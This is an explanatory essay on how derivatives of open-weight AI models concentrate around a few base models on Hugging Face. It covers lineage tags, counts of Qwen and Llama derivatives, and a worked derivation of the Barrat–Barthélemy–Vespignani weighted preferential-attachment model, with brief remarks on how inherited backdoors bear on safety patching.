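# Preferential attachment and the concentration of open-weight model derivatives: what explains it, and what it means for safety patches

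## Base models, derivatives and the graph that links them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and other companies release such models, and other people turn them into new ones, such as a version that drafts legal documents, a compressed copy that fits on a laptop, or a blend of two earlier models. Most of these models are shared on the website Hugging Face. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had more than 2.5 million models in February 2026.

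Most modified models descend from a small number of originals. A well-known candidate explanation for this concentration is preferential attachment, in which newcomers link to whatever already has many links, so early leads grow. Alain Barrat, Marc Barthélemy and Alessandro Vespignani published a weighted form of the rule in 2004. Whether the rule fits AI models is an empirical question that bears on safety, because people who build on a popular model can inherit its defects along with its abilities.

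### Weights, and what their release allows

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program specifies which multiplications and additions the computer performs, and the weights determine what comes out. During training, software sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

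A model's weights are stored in ordinary files. The repository for IBM's *granite-3.1-8b-base*, which has about eight billion parameters, splits them across four files, the first two about 5 gigabytes each. It also contains much smaller files, including a README.md that describes the model and a config.json, under a kilobyte long, that records its architecture.

Nearly all the expense of a model comes from finding the right weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a released model takes only a download, so anyone can start from where the original developer stopped. Most companies withhold the training data and code, however, so outsiders can alter a released model but cannot retrain it from scratch with the bad data removed.

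A company also cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has released them, though it can release a closed model's weights later, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### Five ways to make a derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model, which is called its parent or base model. A base model with no recorded parent is a root base model. Developers make derivatives by five main methods, which differ considerably in what they take from the parent.

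To fine-tune a model, a developer copies all of the parent's weights, continues training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, and saves the result. Any of the weights can change during this training. The finished model is as large as its parent and runs without the parent.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights frozen and adds a small set of new ones. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W$, which is a large table of the model's weights, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a $B$ with eight columns and an $A$ with eight rows add only 65,536. One example adapter in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, for a model with about 350 million parameters, takes up 6.3 megabytes.

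An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights. Anyone who loads it therefore also needs the base model, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) warn in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter behaves unpredictably on a different version of its base model.

Quantization stores the parent's weights at lower numerical precision. Eight billion weights need 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 4 at 4 bits each, so a model that would otherwise need a specialist graphics card can run on a decent laptop. The quantized model is a rounded copy that runs without its parent. Cesarano and Monperrus note that accuracy can drop measurably on tasks that demand exact numerical reasoning, even though the copy often has the same name as the original. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to put quantized versions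 in a separate repository, so a rounded copy with no new training can appear on the site as a separate model.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models without any training. In the simplest case the developer picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes every new weight as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the corresponding weights of the two parents. This weight-by-weight sum only makes sense if the parents share an architecture, and in practice they usually share an ancestor too. The merged model then runs without either of them. People can do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics chip, according to *Model Merging* (2026), which also gives merges as roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

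In distillation, a developer trains a student model, typically a smaller one, to imitate a teacher model's answers to a large number of prompts. Only the teacher's outputs pass to the student, not its weights, so the student can have a quite different architecture. Once trained, the student runs without the teacher.

Only the adapter depends on its parent at run time. The other four kinds of derivative run on their own weights, so they stay the same if the parent's developer changes the parent's files.

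### The base_model tag

Every repository on Hugging Face can carry a model card, the README.md file already mentioned, with a block of structured metadata at the top. One optional field in that block names the parent. For a fine-tune of the IBM model above it would read:

`base_model: ibm-granite/granite-3.1-8b-base`

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the field takes either one identifier or, for merges, a list. The site then infers how the derivative relates to its parent and assigns one of four labels (finetune, adapter, quantized or merge), unless the uploader sets the label by hand. Many software libraries fill in metadata automatically when a developer uploads a model.

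The inference can be wrong. Wei and colleagues illustrate merging with Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose recorded parents include SigLIP 2, an image encoder from Google, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. Those two have different architectures, so their weights can't be averaged; Nvidia connected them as parts of a larger system. Eagle2.5-8B was probably labelled a merge only because its card lists several parents.

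Missing records are a bigger problem than wrong ones. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. Some of the rest are roots, but they look the same as derivatives whose uploaders left the field blank. The tag also identifies a repository, not a dated version of its files, so it does not show which version of the parent a developer copied.

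Hugging Face also has no tag for distillation. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) give some idea of how much the tags leave out in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* They had an AI agent read the papers, model cards and code behind four unusually well-documented model releases, then do the same for everything those releases relied on. The agent found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. It traced part of the training data for DR Tulu, an open model, to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a closed Anthropic model that has no Hugging Face page for a tag to link to. The study counted only dependencies that developers had documented, so the real number is presumably higher.

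### The lineage graph

The tags form a lineage graph, in which each model is a dot and each recorded parent is shown by an arrow. The graph is directed because "made from" runs only one way. It should also contain no cycles, meaning chains of arrows that lead from a model back to itself, because a parent has to exist before anyone can copy it. Without merges, every model has at most one parent and the graph consists of separate family trees. A merge has several parents, so it connects branches, sometimes from different families.

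Wei and colleagues draw each arrow from the derivative to its parent, while Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, draw it from the parent to the derivative. The choice only swaps the names of some quantities. The definitions below follow Wei and colleagues.

Derivatives concentrate around a few models even in a small family such as IBM's Granite 3.1. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, its tree held the root and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. The root had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. None of the quantizations had children, and neither did three of the fine-tunes. The other 128 derivatives therefore all descended from the remaining two fine-tunes, one of which had far more offspring than the other.

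The root in this example appears in the data as "granite-3.1", with no size, although IBM announced the family in several sizes in December 2024. These include the 8-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions that Soule and Bergmann (2024) describe in *IBM Granite 3.1*. Elsewhere in the data, different sizes of one model often count as separate roots.

### Counting links

The vocabulary for describing such a graph is easiest to learn on a smaller one. Here are ten imaginary models, A to J.

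| Model | How its developer made it | Parent | In-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trained from scratch | none | 5 |
| B | fine-tune | A | 2 |
| C | quantization | A | 0 |
| D | adapter | A | 0 |
| E | quantization | A | 0 |
| F | fine-tune | A | 1 |
| G | quantization | B | 0 |
| H | trained from scratch | none | 1 |
| I | fine-tune | H | 0 |
| J | merge | B and F | 0 |

A model's in-degree is the number of arrows that point at it, or the number of its direct derivatives. Derivatives of those derivatives do not count, so A has an in-degree of 5 but 7 descendants, and the Granite root has an in-degree of 18 but 146 descendants. A hub is a model with a very large in-degree (the term is unrelated to the Hugging Face Hub, the website's formal name). In the toy graph, only A comes close to being a hub, with 5 of the 9 arrows.

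Six of the ten models have no derivatives, and the average in-degree, 0.9, describes almost none of them well. In a large graph, this pattern becomes a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the frequency of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. If each derivative's parent were instead picked uniformly at random from a large pool of models, with one derivative per model on average, about one model in nine million would have ten or more derivatives. In a heavy-tailed graph, models with ten derivatives are not unusual, and a few have far more.

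A power law is a particular kind of heavy tail. The share of models with in-degree $k$ follows

$$p(k) \propto k^{-\alpha},$$

usually only above some minimum value of $k$, and $\alpha$ is the power-law exponent. It sets how fast the share falls. With $\alpha = 3$, models with a hundred derivatives are a thousand times rarer than models with ten; with $\alpha = 2$, only a hundred times rarer. A lower exponent thus leaves more room for giant hubs and means more concentration. Ten models are far too few for an estimate, but for the Hugging Face graph Wei and colleagues fitted an exponent of 1.92 to models with at least five derivatives, which makes the factor between ten and a hundred about 83.

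### What the graph has to do with repair

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the user's message. A safety patch is a change to a released model, or to the files that come with it, meant to remove a harmful behaviour or a weakness.

When a developer copies a model, the copy inherits its flaws, including any the developer doesn't know about. Fixing them later requires someone to act on each copy. As Bengio and colleagues observe, a company that hosts a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and Tse and colleagues note that an update works only if people downstream choose to adopt it, which is not guaranteed.

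Weighted preferential attachment is one possible explanation for why derivatives concentrate on so few models, but the popular models might also be better, newer, available in more sizes, or easier to use with existing tools. It is also unclear whether this concentration helps or hinders repair. A flaw in a hub can spread to many derivatives. But a hub is also the obvious place to look for flaws, and repairing one could help fix many derivatives if their developers rebuild them from the repaired version.

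## How concentrated derivatives are, and how the counting changes the answer

Wei and colleagues measured the lineage graph as of 3 February 2026. They searched the metadata of 2,556,240 models for each model's parent, first in the base_model tag and then in three other fields, including the adapter setting that specifies which model the adapter runs on. They discarded faulty links, such as those from a model to itself. The remaining graph has 685,139 models and 682,785 links. Of these models, 61,386 are roots and about 624,000 are derivatives, or roughly ten per root.

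Adapters (270,177) and fine-tunes (243,502) make up most of the derivatives, followed by quantizations (124,908) and merges (14,455). These counts plus the roots exceed the number of models in the graph by about 29,000, so some models are probably counted in two categories.

The average of ten per root hides enormous variation. Most models attract few derivatives or none, and the power law that Wei and colleagues fitted, with its exponent of 1.92, puts a great many links on a few hubs. To see how many, sort the models into bands by in-degree: 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on. Each band contains about 8.3 times fewer models than the band below it, but those models have ten times as many derivatives each. The total number of links therefore rises slightly from one band to the next, by a factor of

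$$10^{\,2-\alpha} = 10^{0.08} \approx 1.2.$$

If the exponent were 3, each band would hold a tenth as many links as the band below it. The rise can't continue indefinitely, because the graph has fewer than 700,000 links. Whether weighted attachment can produce an exponent this low is a separate question.

### The largest component is not one family

A connected component is a set of models joined by links, regardless of the links' direction. The largest one contains 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the graph. These models do not all descend from a single ancestor, since they include Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, none of which was made from either of the others.

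Merges join model families into larger components. Without merges, each component would have exactly one root, but the graph has 61,386 roots in only 29,362 components, an average of more than two. The largest component has 24,531 more links than are needed to connect it, about nine-tenths of all such surplus links in the graph, and only models with several recorded parents can supply them. Some of those models aren't strictly merges. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, links two families whose weights have never mixed.

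No single root's descendants can therefore exceed the 43.7%, and the largest family is probably a good deal smaller.

### Wide trees, with a few long branches

Most model family trees are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues, who collected 1.86 million models in 2025, found that in many trees, lots of people copy one model but few people copy the copies. Some branches, however, run to nearly 40 generations.

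Their counts for fine-tuning alone give a better idea of the balance. They found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune but only 40,922 chains from grandparent to parent to child, so about 79% of fine-tunes came directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent of its own. The same data contain almost 120 million pairs of siblings, nearly all of them from hubs, since a single model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs.

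Language models have deeper trees than this overall figure suggests. According to Horwitz and colleagues, over 96% of vision models are one step from their root, but only 55% of language models are. Nearly half of the language models therefore descend from the original through at least one other derivative, often by a different developer.

Few models serve as these intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues found 29,286 models with both a parent and derivatives of their own, under 5% of all the derivatives in their graph. Such models were also rare in the Granite 3.1 tree.

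Wei and colleagues also tested whether developers switch from a parent to one of its offspring. For each intermediate model they counted the derivatives that appeared in the 90 days after its release: $X$ from that model but not its parent, $Z$ from its parent but not the model, and $Y$ from both. They then computed

$$\frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z},$$

which is 1 if everyone switches and −1 if nobody does. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1, so developers mostly went on copying the parent. Part of this is arithmetic, though. If a hub attracts 200 new derivatives while its child attracts 20, the child scores −0.82, even though 20 derivatives is far more than most models ever get.

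### The lead changed hands while concentration persisted

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best data on trends over time. It follows about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and counts the new derivatives of each company's models every month. It includes a derivative only if it names one of these models as its parent and has more than five downloads. It excludes copies in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers, because they would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

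In January 2024, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new derivatives, while European models, mostly from the French company Mistral, accounted for 58%. Meta's share, from its Llama models, peaked at 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, Qwen had 69%, Meta 11% and European models 4%. All Chinese models together had 70%, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese companies shared about one percentage point.

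So the field was concentrated throughout, but around three different companies in just over two years. Any explanation of the concentration has to allow for these changes in the leading company.

The 69% is probably higher than in a normal month, since Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 to March 2026 as 40% or more and slowly growing. These are shares of new derivatives only, so a fall in Llama's share doesn't remove existing Llama derivatives, which people may go on using for years.

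### Five counts of Qwen's derivatives

Totals published in 2026 for Qwen derivatives range from 113,000 to 300,000. Most come from Hugging Face's seasonal surveys of its own site. Hugging Face (2026) published the spring survey in March. Constellation Research quotes the summer survey, published in August. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), covers the autumn survey, published on 30 November. The highest total comes from an Alibaba statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

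| Count | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| over 113,000 | March | derivatives of the Qwen family, spring survey |
| over 200,000 | March | all models that tag Qwen, spring survey |
| 151,448 | August | Qwen-based models, summer survey |
| over 300,000 | August | derivatives in the Qwen "ecosystem", Alibaba's statement |
| over 170,000 | November | models built on Qwen, autumn survey |

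Three of the five figures agree quite well after allowing for growth. According to the summer survey, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day over the first seven months of 2026, or 38,000 to 45,000 in all. Subtracting that from 151,448 gives 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of the year, so the spring figure probably dates from around January, even though it was published in March. Four more months at the same rate would bring the total to between 173,000 and 177,000 by the end of November, which fits "over 170,000".

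The other two figures measure something broader. A model can presumably carry a Qwen tag, for instance because of its architecture, without naming a Qwen model as its parent, which would explain most of the gap between 113,000 and 200,000. Alibaba's figure may include models on other sites, such as the company's own ModelScope, but Fortune doesn't report how Alibaba counted them. The narrow series is the safest for comparisons with other companies.

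### The same models as 8% and as 69%

How dominant Qwen looks depends even more on what its derivatives are compared with. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the summer survey, the number of public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. At 180 to 210 a day, Qwen derivatives make up only 7 to 8% of these new repositories, but they were 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February.

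Most of the difference comes from the denominator. The 2,500 new uploads include new root models, image and speech models, robot controllers, abandoned experiments, and many derivatives whose uploaders named no parent. In Wei and colleagues' data, about 24% of all models were derivatives with a recorded parent. If that holds for new uploads, about 600 of the 2,500 are recorded derivatives, and Qwen's share of those is already around 30%. Lambert and Brand then remove derivatives of anything other than their 1,500 language models, along with repackaged copies and models with hardly any downloads. Their filters remove some Qwen derivatives too, but evidently a smaller proportion of them than of the others.

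Qwen's share of all existing derivatives is lower than its share of new ones. It had about 113,000 derivatives at the start of 2026, or about 18% of the 624,000 in Wei and colleagues' graph, though the two counts may use slightly different rules. By November, Qwen derivatives were roughly 6% of all public models on the site, which 凤凰网 put at over 3 million.

All of these percentages are correct. The 69% is the most relevant to someone who wants to know what language model developers currently choose as a base, but it is a poor guide to what a random file on Hugging Face descends from.

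### Repositories, families and organisations

Lineage graphs link individual repositories, while most headlines are about families or companies. A family or company can lead by a wide margin without having the repository with the most children. In Laufer and colleagues' data, that repository was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to Fortune, so its 151,448 derivatives average about 330 per model.

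Meta also looks nearly twice as large when derivatives are counted by organisation rather than by model family. In the summer survey, Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama but 2.6 times as many as Meta as a whole. These ratios imply about 32,000 derivatives for Llama and 58,000 for Meta. Google, with 82,506, is second to Alibaba among organisations.

Unsloth, which ranks third, trains no major base model of its own. It is a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, many of them Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer who fine-tunes one of these copies normally records Unsloth's repository as the parent. A fine-tuned Qwen copy therefore counts toward Unsloth's total of direct derivatives, but toward Alibaba's if each model is traced back to its root.

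The right unit to count depends on the problem. A backdoor in one repository's weights passes only to models made from that repository or its descendants. A flaw in training data that a company used for every size of a model could affect the whole family, including branches that the graph shows as unconnected. For repairs, the relevant unit is usually the organisation, because it decides whether to publish a fixed version.

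### Derivatives and downloads

Downloads are also very concentrated, but partly on different models from those with the most derivatives. The spring survey found that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In the summer survey, according to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

The two surveys give very different figures for the least-downloaded models. In spring, about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads; in summer, 85.6% did. Growth in the number of models can't explain the increase, because the share would have risen only to about 60% even if nobody had downloaded any of the 530,000 models that appeared in between. The surveys must have counted models or downloads differently, so small differences between editions are weak evidence of real change.

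In Laufer and colleagues' data, FLUX.1-dev had the most children, but the most downloaded model was Falconsai's nsfw_image_detection, which detects explicit images. Many automatic moderation systems may well use this detector, which would require downloading it repeatedly but not modifying it.

Company rankings also depend on what is counted. Qwen leads Llama by 4.7 to 1 in derivatives but by only about 2 to 1 in total downloads, with 942 million against 476 million by March 2026 in Lambert and Brand's data. The ranking by actual use is different again. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, DeepSeek produced 31.1% of the open-model text in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2%. Meta's recorded share had fallen from 37.4% a year earlier to zero, although its models still attracted 11% of new derivatives the following month. The zero may mean only that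 no Meta model was in the top ten, because OpenRouter supplied figures for just the ten most used open models each month. Lambert and Brand conclude that the various measures of use follow the same trends as downloads, which seems fair for the rise of Chinese models in general but much less so for individual companies.

Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests a model's files. A test script that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Counting derivatives avoids this problem because each one needs its own repository, and it is a better measure of what can inherit a flaw. But it is a poor measure of how many people a flaw would reach, because a derivative with no users counts the same as one with ten million.

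### What the graph leaves out

Nearly three-quarters of the models that Wei and colleagues started with are missing from their graph, mostly because the metadata list no parent. If the omissions were random, the exponent of the tail would change little. For example, if the metadata listed a parent for only a random third of derivatives, every large hub would appear with about a third of its true in-degree, but the ratios between hubs would stay about the same.

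The omissions are unlikely to be random, however. Laufer and colleagues found that models without family ties are far more likely to lack a model card, which suggests that the graph overrepresents careful developers and those whose software fills in the card. About 30% of the derivatives in their data have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and such phrases appear only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters. An adapter's configuration also names its base model even if the card does not, which may be part of the reason adapters are the largest group in Wei and colleagues' graph. Laufer and colleagues add that changes to Hugging Face's website alter what uploaders report, so a trend over several years can reflect changes to the site as well as changes in the models.

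Related base models can also be counted as separate families. Laufer and colleagues do this even with two sizes of one release, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B. The same happens with successive versions when the developer trains the new one from scratch or doesn't name the old one. The count of 61,386 roots therefore overstates the number of independent origins, and in-degree understates how heavily derivatives concentrate on one company's work.

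Distillation leaves a different kind of gap, because the link from student to teacher is missing. A student trained from scratch appears as a root, and one that started from existing weights appears as a derivative of those weights. A teacher could therefore have an in-degree of zero even if thousands of models were trained on its outputs.

Some links that do appear in the data mean very little. Lambert and Brand attribute a June 2024 spike in their series mostly to spam that met their minimum number of downloads. They also say Qwen became the most popular base model "as early as June 2024", a claim that probably rests on the same spike, since Meta's share peaked two months later. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* puts Qwen first in derivatives only by mid-2025. It counts the cumulative total, which would lag behind the monthly figures, but a full year seems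 a long lag.

Automation is likely to make such problems worse. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, counting datasets and applications as well as models. Many of these uploads may be useful, but if one person with an agent can publish a hundred fine-tunes in an afternoon, the number of derivatives is a weaker measure of how many people chose a particular base model.

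Public counts don't include private derivatives. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customers' letters has good reason to keep the result private, and there is no public record of how many such models exist. Commercial fine-tuning services add to their number. Hugging Face notes that Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, builds all its model options on open weights. Customers can use a model they train there without uploading it to a public site.

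## How weighted preferential attachment works

The weighted attachment rule from 2004 grows a network one node at a time, as a lineage graph grows with each new derivative. The rule extends three simpler models, which contain most of its mathematics.

### Words, citations and web pages

In *On a class of skew distribution functions* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon noted that unrelated kinds of data have similar lopsided distributions. For instance, a few words account for much of any text, and a few scientists write a large share of all papers. He suspected that if these data have anything in common, it is the probability mechanism that produces them.

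In the model for text, the next word is new with a fixed probability $\psi$. Otherwise it repeats a word picked at random from the text so far, so a word that has appeared 50 times is 50 times as likely to be picked as one that has appeared once. In a long text, word frequencies then follow a power law with exponent $1 + 1/(1-\psi)$, a result that Ferrer i Cancho and Servedio restate. If one word in eleven is new, the exponent is 2.1. Bornholdt and Ebel later applied the model to the web in *World-Wide Web scaling exponent from Simon's 1955 model*, treating pages as words and links as their occurrences. With a measured growth rate for the web, they also got 2.1, which matches the measured exponent for links between pages.

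Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, applied the idea to citations in 1976. In his model, each new paper cites $m$ older ones on average and tends to cite those that already have many citations. If the chance of being cited were strictly proportional to existing citations, a paper with none could never get its first. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* therefore counts publication itself as a first citation. A paper with nine citations is then ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with none.

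More generally, a node with in-degree $k$ can attract links in proportion to $k + a$, where $a$ is its starting attractiveness. Price's choice was $a = 1$. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin, in *Structure of Growing Networks* (2000), solved the model exactly for any $a$ and found that the in-degree exponent is

$$2 + \frac{a}{m}.$$

With ten citations per paper and $a = 1$, the exponent is 2.1. Raising $a$ to 10 raises the exponent to 3, because unpopular papers have a better chance of being cited and the most-cited papers receive fewer citations. If $a$ is very large, existing citations hardly matter and the power law disappears.

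Barabási and Albert gave the rule its current name in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). In their version, each new node brings exactly $m$ links and attaches them to existing nodes with probability proportional to each node's total number of links, incoming and outgoing. Every node starts with $m$ outgoing links, so none starts at zero. This is the same as setting $a = m$ above, so the exponent is 3 for every $m$.

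Barabási and Albert also checked whether the model needs both growth and preference. When new nodes linked to existing ones uniformly at random, the heavy tail disappeared. When they fixed the number of nodes and added only links, a power law appeared for a while, but eventually every node was connected to every other.

Real networks don't all have an exponent of exactly 3. Barabási and Albert's own data gave 2.1 for the web, 2.3 for film actors who had appeared together, and about 4 for an American power grid. The 2004 model is attractive partly because its exponent can vary.

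### The 2004 model

In *Weighted evolving networks*, Barrat, Barthélemy and Vespignani give every link a weight that measures the connection's intensity. These weights are unrelated to the weights inside an AI model. A node's strength, $s_i$, is the sum of the weights on its links. The original motivation was airports, where passengers from a new route also fill seats on connecting flights.

The network starts as a few linked nodes and grows by repeating three steps:

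1. A newcomer arrives with $m$ links and attaches each to an existing node. It picks node $i$ with probability $s_i / \sum_j s_j$, the node's share of all strength in the network.
2. Each new link gets a weight of 1.
3. The chosen node's existing links gain a total extra weight of $\delta$, the reinforcement parameter. They share it in proportion to their current weights, so the link between $i$ and $j$ goes from $w_{ij}$ to $w_{ij} + \delta\, w_{ij}/s_i$.

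The chosen node thus gains $1 + \delta$ in strength. Its neighbours gain $\delta$ in total, because a link's weight counts towards the nodes at both ends.

*Modeling the evolution of weighted networks*, a longer paper by Barrat, Barthélemy and Vespignani on the same model, describes this as "busy get busier". It suggests a $\delta$ below 1 for scientific collaboration, where finding a new co-author probably doesn't make a scientist write more with the old ones. With $\delta$ near 1, the existing links also carry all the activity that a new link brings. With $\delta$ above 1, they gain more activity than the new link brought.

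### One step by hand

Suppose node A has links to B, C and D, each with weight 1. A has a strength of 3 and the others have 1 each, so the total is 6 and A's chance of getting the next link is 3/6, or 0.5. Now a new node, E, is added with a single link to B.

If $\delta = 0$, B's strength rises to 2, E has 1, and the other strengths stay the same. The total is now 8, so A's chance falls to 3/8.

If $\delta = 1$, the link between A and B also gains weight. It is B's only existing link, so it receives the whole extra unit and its weight rises from 1 to 2. A's strength is now 4, B's is 3 and the total is 10, so A's chance is 4/10.

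| Node | Chance before E joins | Chance after, $\delta = 0$ | Chance after, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| E | none | 0.125 | 0.1 |

A loses some of its lead either way, but it loses less when $\delta = 1$ because B's success also strengthens A. The extra chance A keeps comes from C, D and E, whose links gained no weight. With a very large $\delta$, A and B would each have a chance close to 0.5 and the other three would have almost none.

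### How fast a node grows

A node $i$ can gain strength when a new node links to it or to one of its neighbours. Let $S$ be the total strength of the network, and let time $t$ be the number of nodes added so far.

Each of a newcomer's $m$ links goes to $i$ with probability $s_i/S$, and each link that does adds $1 + \delta$ to $s_i$. On average, each newcomer therefore directly increases $s_i$ by $m(1+\delta)s_i/S$.

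For the indirect gain, take a neighbour $j$. Each new link goes to $j$ with probability $s_j/S$, and when it does, the link between $i$ and $j$ gains $\delta\, w_{ij}/s_j$. Multiplying the two cancels $s_j$. A strong neighbour attracts more newcomers, but it also splits each $\delta$ over more weight, and these effects balance exactly. Adding up over all neighbours gives $m\delta s_i/S$. The total rate is

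$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \frac{m(1+2\delta)\,s_i}{S}.$$

Every new link adds $2 + 2\delta$ to $S$, because its own weight of 1 and the extra $\delta$ each count at two ends. After $t$ newcomers, then, $S \approx 2m(1+\delta)t$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \frac{2\delta+1}{2\delta+2}\cdot\frac{s_i}{t}.$$

Node $i$, which joined at time $i$, started with $m$ links of weight 1 and so had strength $m$. The solution is

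$$s_i(t) = m\,(t/i)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{where } \beta = \frac{2\delta+1}{2\delta+2}.$$

This formula gives an average and ignores chance, which matters a good deal while a node has only a few links. Barrat and colleagues compared it with simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and found close agreement.

The power law follows from the growth formula. At time $t$, only nodes that joined before a certain moment have had time to exceed a given strength $s$. Setting $s_i(t) = s$ and solving for $i$ puts that moment at $t\,(m/s)^{(2\delta+2)/(2\delta+1)}$. Nodes arrive at a steady rate, so the fraction above $s$ is simply $(m/s)^{(2\delta+2)/(2\delta+1)}$. The share of nodes *at* strength $s$ falls one power faster than the fraction above it, which gives an exponent of

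$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{2\delta+2}{2\delta+1} = \frac{4\delta+3}{2\delta+1}.$$

The distribution of links per node has the same exponent, because the number of links a strong node has is proportional to its strength. With $\delta = 0$, every link keeps a weight of 1, so a node's strength equals its number of links and the model reduces to Barabási and Albert's, with $\gamma = 3$. As $\delta$ grows, $\gamma$ falls towards 2.

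| $\delta$ | Growth in a node's strength while the network grows a hundredfold | Exponent for links per node, $\gamma$ | Exponent for link weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 3.00 | none (all weights are 1) |
| 0.5 | 22 times | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 32 times | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 46 times | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 81 times | 2.05 | 2.10 |

Most of the fall in $\gamma$ happens by $\delta = 1$. For any finite $\delta$, $\gamma$ stays above 2, so it never reaches the 1.92 measured on Hugging Face.

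### Attachment by degree after all

New nodes in this model attach to existing nodes based only on strength, yet the network grows much as if attachment were based on the number of links, a result Barrat and colleagues call striking.

The growth rates explain it. When a node gets a new link, its strength rises by $1 + \delta$. Over the same period it gains another $\delta$ on average through its neighbours, since the indirect rate is $\delta/(1+\delta)$ times the direct one. Each link beyond the original $m$ is therefore worth $2\delta + 1$ in strength, and a node with $k$ links in total has, on average,

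$$s = m + (2\delta+1)(k-m) = (2\delta+1)k - 2m\delta.$$

The 2004 letter shortens this to $s = (2\delta+1)k$, which is accurate for hubs. With $m = \delta = 1$, a node with 100 links has an average strength of 298, and the short formula gives 300. The short formula gives 3 for a new node with one link, but the true value is 1.

That small error matters. If strength were exactly proportional to the number of links, new nodes would attach as in Barabási and Albert's model, and $\gamma$ would be 3 for every $\delta$. The exponent falls below 3 only because new nodes are weaker than their number of links suggests. With $\delta = 1$, a large hub attracts 1.5 times as many links as it would under attachment by degree, while a new node attracts half as many.

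The same formula connects the model to Price's. In-degree is $k - m$, so strength is proportional to in-degree plus $m/(2\delta+1)$. This is Price's rule with $a = m/(2\delta+1)$, so reinforcement in effect lowers a newcomer's starting attractiveness. The general exponent $2 + a/m$ becomes $2 + 1/(2\delta+1)$, which is $\gamma$ again.

So in-degrees alone can't show whether reinforcement took place. An exponent of 2.33 fits the weighted model with $\delta = 1$ and an unweighted model with $a = m/3$ equally well. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that people often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment, but here the exponent doesn't even distinguish between two versions of it.

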